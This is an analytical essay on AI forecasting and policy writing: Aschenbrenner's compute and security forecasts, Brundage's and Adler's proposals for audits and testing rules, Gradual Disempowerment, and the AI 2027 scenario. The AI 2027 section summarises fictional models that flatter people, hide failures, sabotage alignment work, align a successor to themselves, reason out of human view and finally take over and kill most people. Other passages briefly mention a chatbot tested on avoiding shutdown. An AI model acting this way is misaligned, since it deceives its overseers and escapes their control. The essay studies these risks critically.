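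These are good reasons to expect some speedup, but Aschenbrenner bases the tenfold figure on finding it "hard to believe" that they would achieve less. Suppose a project now takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. Instant thinking would only double the speed. A tenfold speedup would also require cutting the waiting to about five weeks. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading labs, which he attributed to a lack of computation. Aschenbrenner answered that few academics worked on the right problems and that they could not see the labs' unpublished knowledge. He also passed on a rumor that Google DeepMind had far more computation for experiments than OpenAI without being far ahead. His first answer is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much these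 factors matter compared with the lack of computation.

Partial automation creates another delay. If AI did 70% of a researcher's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepted this and sketched a slower path. In 2026 or 2027, AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A year later it would do more than 90% of the work and at least triple the pace. Full automation and a tenfold speedup would come in 2028 or 2029. He may well be right that the last few tasks will take just one more generation of models, but his only evidence is the general speed of progress.

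He also considered whether algorithms might be close to a physical limit. Another 25 OOMs of efficiency would be impossible, since a lab could then train GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations. Five more are probably possible, since they would only repeat the last decade's gains and human brains learn from far less data than language models do.

The most technical objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner had worked on this question as an economist, and he agreed that each further OOM takes more effort than the last. But if algorithms become 100 times as efficient, the same chips can run roughly 100 times as many automated researchers, so progress accelerates if the next hundredfold gain is only 10 times as hard and slows down if it is 1,000 times as hard. Algorithms had improved by half an OOM a year, or a hundredfold in four years, while he guessed that the research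 effort at a leading lab had grown about tenfold. He concluded that the returns were good enough to sustain an explosion. Even if they weren't, he argued, a one-time increase from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would still bring several OOMs.

This calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, but during those four years the labs also had a rapidly growing supply of chips for experiments. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips, so the past doesn't show how far researchers could get without a matching increase in computation. The objection about ideas therefore raises the shortage of computation for experiments again, which is the weakest point in Aschenbrenner's argument. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later supported his claim that full automation would give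 labs vastly more researchers and much faster progress, and separately considered whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating on the same hardware.

### Clusters, power and money to 2030

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner calculated how many chips and how much electricity another six years of the trend would require. He measured clusters in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

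| Year | Largest cluster (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power | World AI investment per year | AI's power use, as a share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
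| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

The last column includes AI clusters worldwide and uses American electricity only for scale. Aschenbrenner labeled both his tables back-of-the-envelope calculations. A cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices, so his figure of about $1 trillion assumes that chips will deliver about five times as much computing per dollar by 2030. He assumed no improvement in power efficiency, however, and allowed one kilowatt per H100 equivalent throughout.

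*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that computing performance per watt had been improving by a factor of 1.34 a year. Seven years of improvement at that rate would cut Aschenbrenner's 100 GW to about 13 GW. The same study extrapolates that the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Aschenbrenner expected efficiency gains to slow, and thought that companies would use any unexpected gain for more computation. Even so, extending straight lines from slightly different data gives costs that differ by a factor of five, so his method is less certain than he makes it sound.

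He argued that the money would come because AI revenue was doubling every six months. OpenAI's had reached a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. From this he extrapolated "very naively" that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. Strict doubling from $2 billion would take about 34 months to reach $100 billion, at the end of 2026. He also cited precedents for investing $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of American GDP. British railway companies, for example, invested a total of about 40% of a year's GDP over the 1840s. The precedents make the 2027 figure believable, but they give much less support to the $8 trillion for 2030, which probably requires AI to have already begun replacing a lot of paid work.

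Aschenbrenner considered electricity the tightest constraint and natural gas the answer. A 100 GW cluster would need about $100 billion worth of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months. He wanted the government to relax environmental and permitting rules because he feared that companies would otherwise build the clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, which could seize them or steal the models.

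### Secrets, alignment and China

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner thought the weights would need protection from states once AI could do research. He thought the algorithmic secrets, the methods for training better models, needed it immediately, because the labs were already inventing the methods that would get past the data limit. He estimated that these methods would be worth as much to China as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and warned that without better security key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months.

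His best evidence of weak security was Google DeepMind's own admission. Its safety framework had security levels from 0 to 4, with 4 needed for any real chance against the most capable states, and the company put itself at 0. Most of the rest was rumor or his own impression, such as talk at parties and screens that people could read through office windows. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks, strict vetting and monitoring of staff, secure rooms for all research, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He argued that it was better to do research at 90% speed and keep an advantage than to lose the whole advantage to theft. That comparison is too favorable to him, because thieves might get only part of the advantage, and intense vetting and isolation could slow research by more than 10%.

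Aschenbrenner wrote that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, was unsolved but solvable for AI much smarter than people. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people can't reliably rate work they don't understand. He expected the first automated researchers to be far better than people at some tasks already, so this difficulty would arise at the start of the intelligence explosion, when there was least time to deal with it. He thought it might be necessary to pause for six months or to spend a large share of computing power on alignment research.

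He wanted an American lead partly to make that pause possible. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the United States could safely slow down with a lead of two years, but not with a lead of two months. His example of a technological lead in war was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31 in a 100-hour ground war. He argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive, and a lead of months could be enough. He thought the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

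In 2024 Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs, but Aschenbrenner saw a clear way for China to catch up. China could already make chips of the same generation as those that trained GPT-4, though they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. It had built about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total, and it could steal the algorithms.

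Aschenbrenner expected the American government to respond with some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so they would not have to become state property. In his plan, a coalition of democracies would then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on its military use, as the United States had done with nuclear power.

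### Whether race rhetoric helps cause the race

If two governments believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, both have a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner's own account makes this worry more serious. He wrote that the "saving grace" of the labs' poor security was that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet understood the importance of AGI, but he wrote this while publishing a long argument for its importance. The national project he predicted would draw far more attention to AGI than any essay.

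Aschenbrenner answers that China would notice anyway as AI began to automate software engineering and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a fair defense of publishing, since one writer could hardly have kept the subject quiet and American officials needed to know about the security problem. It is a much weaker defense of the government project. Whether the project calms or intensifies the race depends on how China interprets it, and he gives little attention to what a Chinese government would do if it believed him. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it was finished. A larger American lead would give American researchers more time for safety, but it would also increase the risk of sabotage or attack during the most dangerous period.

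He dismissed an early treaty on safety as "fanciful". By the time both governments took the danger seriously, he argued, they would also understand the military stakes, and either could break out of an agreement by starting an intelligence explosion. The risk of a breakout is a strong objection if the explosion takes less than a year, because inspectors would have little time to detect cheating. If it takes several years, as in his own slower variant, a treaty has a better chance. His case against negotiating therefore depends on the tenfold acceleration, an uncertain estimate that much of his other advice also depends on.

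### The dated claims

The essays contain many claims that readers can compare with later events. For example, analysts had recently expected Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be $120 billion to $130 billion, but Aschenbrenner thought it was obvious that it would be over $200 billion. The table's right-hand column shows how firmly he stated each claim.

| Date | Claim | How he put it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The world invests $100 billion to $200 billion in AI | Rough estimate |
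| Late 2024 or early 2025 | OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of about $10 billion a year | If the trend holds |
| Within a model generation or two | Models master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions | "I expect" |
| 2025 | Nvidia's revenue is over $200 billion | "Pretty obvious" |
| By June 2026 | Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | "Will", unless security improves |
| About 2026 | A company such as Google or Microsoft earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | "Plausibly" |
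| About 2026 | The largest cluster has about 1 million H100 equivalents and uses about 1 GW | Rough extrapolation |
| About 2026 | AI investment reaches about $500 billion a year | Rough extrapolation |
| 2026 or 2027 | AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 | Slower variant |
| 2027 | AI investment passes $1 trillion a year | "Could be" |
| End of 2027 | Effective compute is 3 to 6 OOMs above GPT-4's | Expected, with a best guess of about 5 |
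| 2027 | Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible", later "on course" |
| 2027 or 2028 | The US government has some form of AGI project | "Will" |
| About 2028 | The largest cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars and uses about 10 GW | Rough extrapolation |
| 2028 or 2029 | AI research runs at least ten times as fast and leads to superintelligence | Slower variant |
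| End of the decade | Superintelligence exists | "Likely" |
| About 2030 | One cluster costs over $1 trillion and uses about 100 GW | Rough extrapolation |

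## October 2024 onward: readiness and strategy writing by less-known former lab researchers

Aschenbrenner's advice depends heavily on AI research speeding up tenfold. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI six months after him, wanted companies and governments to prepare in ways that would make sense at almost any speed. Brundage had spent more than six years at the company, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team, and he published a long post explaining why he was leaving. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either.

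### What "ready" means

Obsolete's *End of an Era*, which quotes the post at length, reports that Brundage defined readiness as, roughly, the ability to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" safely, securely and beneficially. By this definition, a company could be ready for a chatbot but not for an agent that runs its computer network. He did not have in mind a single moment when AGI arrives. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* reports that he thought "AGI" was an overloaded phrase that made people think in binary terms, and that he had helped create OpenAI's five-level scale of AI ability, which ends with AI that can do the work of an organization.

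Brundage's claim was milder than it sounded in headlines. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it, and he treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. The claim is also hard to test, because he didn't specify what level of AI to be ready for or which safeguards would count as being ready. He was more specific in what he asked of Congress, which was to fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think more clearly about AI policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that it could track where advanced chips went after export.

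In the same post he explained why he had changed his mind about the value of forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. He had once told effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, that such forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many policies make sense regardless of the date. He later came to believe that most policymakers act only when a problem seems urgent.

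Two months later, Brundage tried to convey the urgency in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, a response to OpenAI's announcement of o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1. He wrote that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to arrive within a few years. He reasoned that AI systems can learn by trial and error to beat people at any well-defined task, that the labs had plenty of ideas for turning computation into ability, and that neither chips nor energy would run out barring a war or a government crackdown. But much valuable work is not well defined, so the argument has the same gap as Aschenbrenner's step from exam scores to research.

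Brundage admitted that he had no airtight argument. He asked readers to "please, please trust me" that the labs' chief executives were not exaggerating, though readers shouldn't need to trust him if, as he also said, the labs held no secret insight and the evidence was all public.

He wanted the United States to have comprehensive AI regulation and far more technical staff in government by the end of 2025. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that the country still had no federal AI regulation in January 2026. The end of 2025 was his deadline for action, so missing it does not make his forecast wrong. The forecast remains open because "the next few years" has no clear end.

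### An alternative to the race with China

Brundage agreed with Aschenbrenner that security came first, because nobody can govern a model that thieves have copied. He also expected Western countries to stay ahead of China, but disagreed with Aschenbrenner about how much that lead would help. In his resignation post, Brundage argued that treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies would encourage companies to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of an attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. He thought autocratic countries already had enough hardware and know-how to build very sophisticated systems, so Western governments would need their cooperation even if they stayed ahead.

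In February 2025, Brundage wrote in *Miles's Substack* that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was one more sign that superhuman AI would be cheaper to build than most people thought, and that no one would monopolize it. In April, he and Grace Werner argued that the United States therefore had to balance competition with cooperation. If a second country can build the same thing a year or two later, winning the race gives the first country only a temporary lead.

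Steven Adler, who had also worked on the AGI Readiness team, reached a similar view by asking what would happen if the United States built AGI first. Even if it did so safely, he argued, China could still build its own, and somebody would still have to keep the most dangerous systems under control. He wanted governments to think less about racing and more about containing powerful AI and verifying what the other side was doing.

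Aschenbrenner's objection that either side could break out of a treaty applies to both men. Brundage himself saw limits to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and is the usual model for international verification. During the crisis over Iran in June 2025, he wrote that an equivalent for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. He had a good argument against relying on a lead, but he had not shown that cooperation would work.

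### Auditing the labs

Brundage's main answer to the question of readiness has been outside auditing. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly in January 2026. The think tank promotes audits and develops standards for them, but doesn't plan to become a large auditing firm. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years.

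The launch came with a paper by more than forty people, including Adler. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Users, insurers, investors and governments need to know whether a lab's safety claims are true.
2. Publishing everything isn't the answer, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.
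3. Companies have a poor record of checking themselves in other industries.
4. Independent experts should therefore see the secret material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust.

They wanted auditors to examine the whole company, not just the models it sells. Testing a public chatbot can't show whether thieves could steal the model's weights, or whether employees are using a more powerful unreleased model without supervision. Auditors would examine computing hardware and internal decisions and interview staff. Because companies change their systems constantly, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Every audit would therefore state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and would expire when those conditions were no longer met.

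The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At Level 2, which they wanted the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more secret information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, and Kahn reported that this would be enough to support international treaties.

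The proposal's greatest strength is that it makes almost no predictions. Brundage argued in *The Launch of AVERI* that the case for it holds even if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity, since independent laboratories already test electrical products. A reader who thinks AGI is forty years away and rejects everything in *AI 2027* can still accept the proposal.

The most serious objection concerns who pays the auditors. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compared AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans and could go to another agency if they disliked one's opinion. The agencies gave top ratings to bad loans because a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency were years away and never large enough to ruin it. Scholl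 was criticizing a plan from Fathom, a nonprofit that would have AI companies choose among licensed verifiers in return for some protection from lawsuits. Fathom also helps fund AVERI, and one of its staff co-wrote the auditing paper.

Brundage and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They proposed standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for friendly auditors, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The central problem is who pays, and Scholl's comparison holds as long as the labs pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues devoted an appendix to the risks of that arrangement and to the alternatives, which they wanted people to explore urgently.

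Auditors also need tests that work. Anka Reuel, another author of the paper, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions about other settings from test results. A thorough audit could still establish that a company ran the tests it promised, even if nobody knew how much the tests proved.

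Illinois lawmakers have adopted something close to this. SB 315 requires audits of the largest developers from 2028, but auditors need only check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, and took their support as a sign that they didn't expect it to be burdensome.

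In September 2026, leading AI companies also made a voluntary promise at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. By November, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside the labs. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, as saying that testers can't change a company's behavior without other tools.

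All this favors Brundage's idea, but it is weak evidence of his influence. Scholl notes that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who now advises AVERI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system of licensed private regulators in 2023. Several people were promoting versions of the idea, and the companies had reasons to accept one because of their own incidents.

### Adler on testing under competition

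Adler had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Steven Adler*. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he said the industry was in "a really bad equilibrium" (Fortune, 2025). Even if a lab sincerely wanted to be careful, he argued, a competitor could catch up by cutting corners, so every lab had a reason to hurry.

In April 2025, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a minimum testing period for new models. Suppose two labs would each like to test a new model for eight weeks. If one does and the other releases after two, the first loses six weeks of sales and publicity. Each fears this, so both release after two weeks, even though both would prefer that everyone took eight. If a rule made both wait, neither would lose sales to the other by testing longer. Two weeks after proposing this, Adler criticized the hope of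 a "race to the top", in which good labs shame the others into copying them. He preferred minimum safety practices for every lab.

This diagnosis is sound, and it doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. The remedy is less certain, because a company can spend eight weeks on poor tests and a national rule doesn't bind foreign competitors. A rule that applies only before public release would also miss what happens inside the lab. Adler had himself pointed out that companies use their models to help secure the systems those models run on, and he wanted companies to monitor that use for signs of deception. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)*, he discussed international rules and audits that would apply before anyone trained a superintelligent model. These would deal with this problem but would be much harder to agree on.

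More than a year later, outside testers still relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", one interviewee told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and he blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. Adler's proposals appear to have had little effect on voluntary testing, the practice he most wanted to change.

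### Losing control without a takeover

*AI 2027* and most other warnings about AI center on a decisive event in which AIs deceive people and then seize control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control without any such event. They contrasted their account with others, including a 2022 paper led by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. After leaving the company, Ngo became more interested in politics and argued in a 2025 talk that AI safety now needed better sociopolitical thinking.

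*Gradual Disempowerment* belongs only partly among the writings of former lab staff. None of its six authors gave a frontier lab as an affiliation. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto had recently spent a sabbatical at Anthropic, but the argument uses nothing that required access to a lab. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
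2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work.
3. If AI does the work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads, because companies can use economic power to change laws and public opinion.
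6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to survive.

About 60% of American GDP has gone to labor for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while labor's share fell to 6%, workers as a group would earn the same as before, but their wages would buy a tenth as large a share of output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and point out that the growth could make it hard to notice. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs.

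Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to those that didn't. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers turn to AI sooner. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The researchers concluded that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They called for ways to measure disempowerment, research on interactions among many AIs and institutions, and policies to protect human influence. They did not say when they expected disempowerment to happen.

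*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this account, like similar ones, assumes technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. There are good reasons to doubt this. Companies that replace their workers lose customers, and a government facing mass unemployment may restrict AI while it still needs votes. Chip production depends on long supply chains that unrest could break. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that societies which failed their people used to collapse because they depended on those people, and that AI would end this dependence. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. People can probably force a change if hardship comes while governments and companies still need human workers, but they may not be able to if prosperity hides their loss of power until nobody needs them.

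Other researchers have used the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a gradual disempowerment scenario into a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI to people who can't afford to live. There is no clear case, though, of a government basing a policy on the original paper.

### Whether dates and stories explain the difference in readership

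Few of these texts include a dated forecast, and none is a story on the scale of *AI 2027*. This may be why fewer people read them, but the evidence is thin. The archive pages of the two newsletters show what appear to be like counts, which in mid-2025 ranged from 6 to 47 for Brundage's posts and from 3 to 38 for Adler's. These counts are low, though likes are a poor measure of readership, especially for newsletters that people read by email.

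Going by the likes in his archive, a rough measure, Adler's readers seem to have preferred something concrete to a policy proposal. His posts on the minimum testing period, the race to the top, internal monitoring, and containment and verification had between 8 and 12 likes. His account of an afternoon spent playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation had 20. His report on whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down had 33, and his report on whether OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT's habit of flattering its users had 38. None of these posts owed its popularity to a date for AGI. A frightening subject wasn't enough to make a post popular either, since his post on AI and bioweapons had 3 likes.

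Brundage's most popular posts included quick responses to DeepSeek R1 and to a speech by Vice President Vance, with 46 likes each, while his detailed comments on a draft European code of practice had 10. News value may matter as much as form. *AI 2027* also had advantages unrelated to its dates, above all Alexander's prose and the large readership of his blog. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these effects.

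The auditing paper was also meant for a different audience of insurers, legislators and company lawyers, who can act on a proposal that very few members of the public have read. Brundage had thought policymakers would need a credible forecast to make them act, but incidents in which AI systems surprised their developers did more to persuade the companies. NPR reported that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of such incidents. For the launch of AVERI, Brundage had used AI systems to roughly compare how closely outsiders scrutinize different technologies. He warned readers not to take the details seriously, but he found that scrutiny either grows slowly over decades or jumps after an accident that kills many people.

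## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario and its reasoning

Kokotajlo's 2021 story stopped short of an AI takeover. On 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which continues through one. Of the five, only Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision and supplied much of the high-level narrative. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Romeo Dean worked part-time and forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts, which Lifland thought contributed a great deal to its success.

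Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. In the first ending they reached, AIs kill almost everybody. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. They explain in a footnote to AI 2027 that this was harder because the situation they had to rescue was already bad.

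Exercises and comments can expose a decision that no real official would make, but they can't show how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, so the team estimated that speed separately.

### From coding agents to two endings

AI 2027 opens in 2025 with AI agents that bungle ordinary errands but already save programmers hours of work. OpenBrain, the fictional American company in the lead, concentrates on AIs that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. There is good reason to expect AIs to master coding first, because a computer can check whether a program works, so a company can generate large numbers of practice problems and mark them automatically. But the scenario also depends on coding skill speeding up research as a whole, and much of that research can't be checked this way.

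In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Two inventions in March produce Agent-3. The first lets a model pass its internal numerical state from one step of thinking to the next, so it no longer has to write its thoughts down as text. The second gives a model extra time or extra copies to find a better answer, trains it to produce such answers quickly, and repeats the process, which is how AlphaGo improved. Using this method on research requires models to judge work that has no clear right answer, a problem Aschenbrenner had left open. OpenBrain solves it in time for Agent-3.

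In the scenario, Agent-3 fully automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with people alone, because someone still has to choose experiments and wait for the results.

Meanwhile China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. It begins to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2. Spies use an insider's credentials to copy the model in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. This part of the scenario assumes that OpenBrain's security remains too weak to stop a state and that China has enough chips to use what it steals. The first assumption is easy to believe given what Google DeepMind had admitted about its own security. The theft keeps DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, only about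 two months behind OpenBrain. With a much longer lead, OpenBrain's managers could slow down without losing it.

The AIs become misaligned because of how OpenBrain trains them. Training rewards answers that look good, so Agent-3 learns to flatter people and cover up its failures. OpenBrain can train out this behavior on tasks where researchers can check the answers, but on other tasks nobody can tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. It knows that its aims differ from the company's and secretly tries to make its successor loyal to itself.

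The step from flattery to conspiracy is large, and it is the least supported part of the scenario's reasoning. Lifland told AXRP that the team had worked out the progression at a whiteboard, and that the decision to make the AIs misaligned probably came from the view most of them held at the start. The plot also relies on the first of the March inventions, which prevents people from reading Agent-4's thoughts. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the AIs still reasoned mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

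OpenBrain does catch Agent-4, though the evidence is circumstantial. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that it had been sabotaging them. Tests of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. After an employee leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to continue.

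In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims. The company and then the government hand over more and more decisions because the AI's advice is better than anyone else's. In 2028 the United States and China agree to create a joint AI, without realizing that the AIs on both sides are misaligned. Robots build factories that build more robots. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people, and they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. This ending requires Agent-4 to succeed at aligning its successor, even though humans had failed to align Agent-4.

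In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, switches to a safer way of building AI, and within a few months has AIs that share its goals. This is possible only if alignment can be solved that quickly. Lifland said the team had tried for some time to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but couldn't make the politics believable. Even the published ending could leave a great deal of power in very few hands.

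### A century of research in about a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long it would take to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. They took the starting date, March 2027, from the scenario. The likelihood of that date was covered by a separate model. For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

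| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Calendar time for a year of human-pace research | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, 30 times as fast and in large numbers | 5 | 10 weeks | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The same for all of AI research | 25 | 15 days | 19 years |
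| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 35 hours | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | 4 hours | |

The first stage would take humans four years without AI help. At a constant multiplier of 5, it would last 0.8 years, or nearly ten months, but the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 during the stage. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the first year's worth of research takes 2 months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6, for a total of just under five months. The published median is about four months because Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed a 15% chance that the first Superhuman Coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher.

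By the same calculation, the 19 years take less than four months and the 95 years about two, so all 118 years of human research fit into roughly ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's overall median is longer, about thirteen months, because any stage could run far over its median and such delays add up. In the scenario, the whole process takes nine months.

The ranges around these medians are very wide. The 80% interval for the last stage runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human work, and the one for superintelligence's arrival runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters the team consulted expected the first two stages to be slower, with medians of about seven months and one year.

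The result is sensitive to the estimates behind the 19-year figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that it takes about 10 years of research to produce an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading lab, and 5 more to match the best one, so total research grows by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the superintelligent researcher as a further jump twice as large, so the total must grow by half two more times, to about 34 years (15 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is 19 more. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the total would then have to double twice, from 20 years to 80. With those 60 additional years of research, the stage would last about eleven months at the same multipliers.

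### Doing more with the same chips

The supplement leaves out growth in computing power, which makes its forecast more cautious in one respect. But chips for experiments would then be scarce, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, because researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much chip time for each hour of thought.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little data on how much having less computation slows researchers down. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that frontier researchers would work at 40% of their current speed with a tenth of the computation and 22% with a thirtieth. Thinking 30 times as fast would then speed up progress by a factor of 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having many more workers and by 2.5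 for making every worker as good as the best, then cut the result by about half because copies of one AI would share its blind spots. This gave a speedup of 26, which they rounded to 25.

Suppose instead that cutting computation to a tenth slowed researchers to 20% of their normal speed. By the same pattern, cutting it to a thirtieth would slow them to about 9%, the 7 would become less than 3, and the final multiplier would be about 11. If progress were strictly proportional to computation, thinking faster would not speed it up. The forecast therefore depends on researchers learning almost as much from far fewer experiments per idea, and on AIs becoming much better at choosing which experiments to run.

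A second method, based on interviews with five current or former employees of frontier labs, gave 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same factor of 2.5 as in the first method, so the agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it looks. A third method, which multiplied a list of separate speedups, gave 417. They set it aside because it felt too high, although they had used a similar list to get the multiplier of 5 for Superhuman Coders. They were open about this, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

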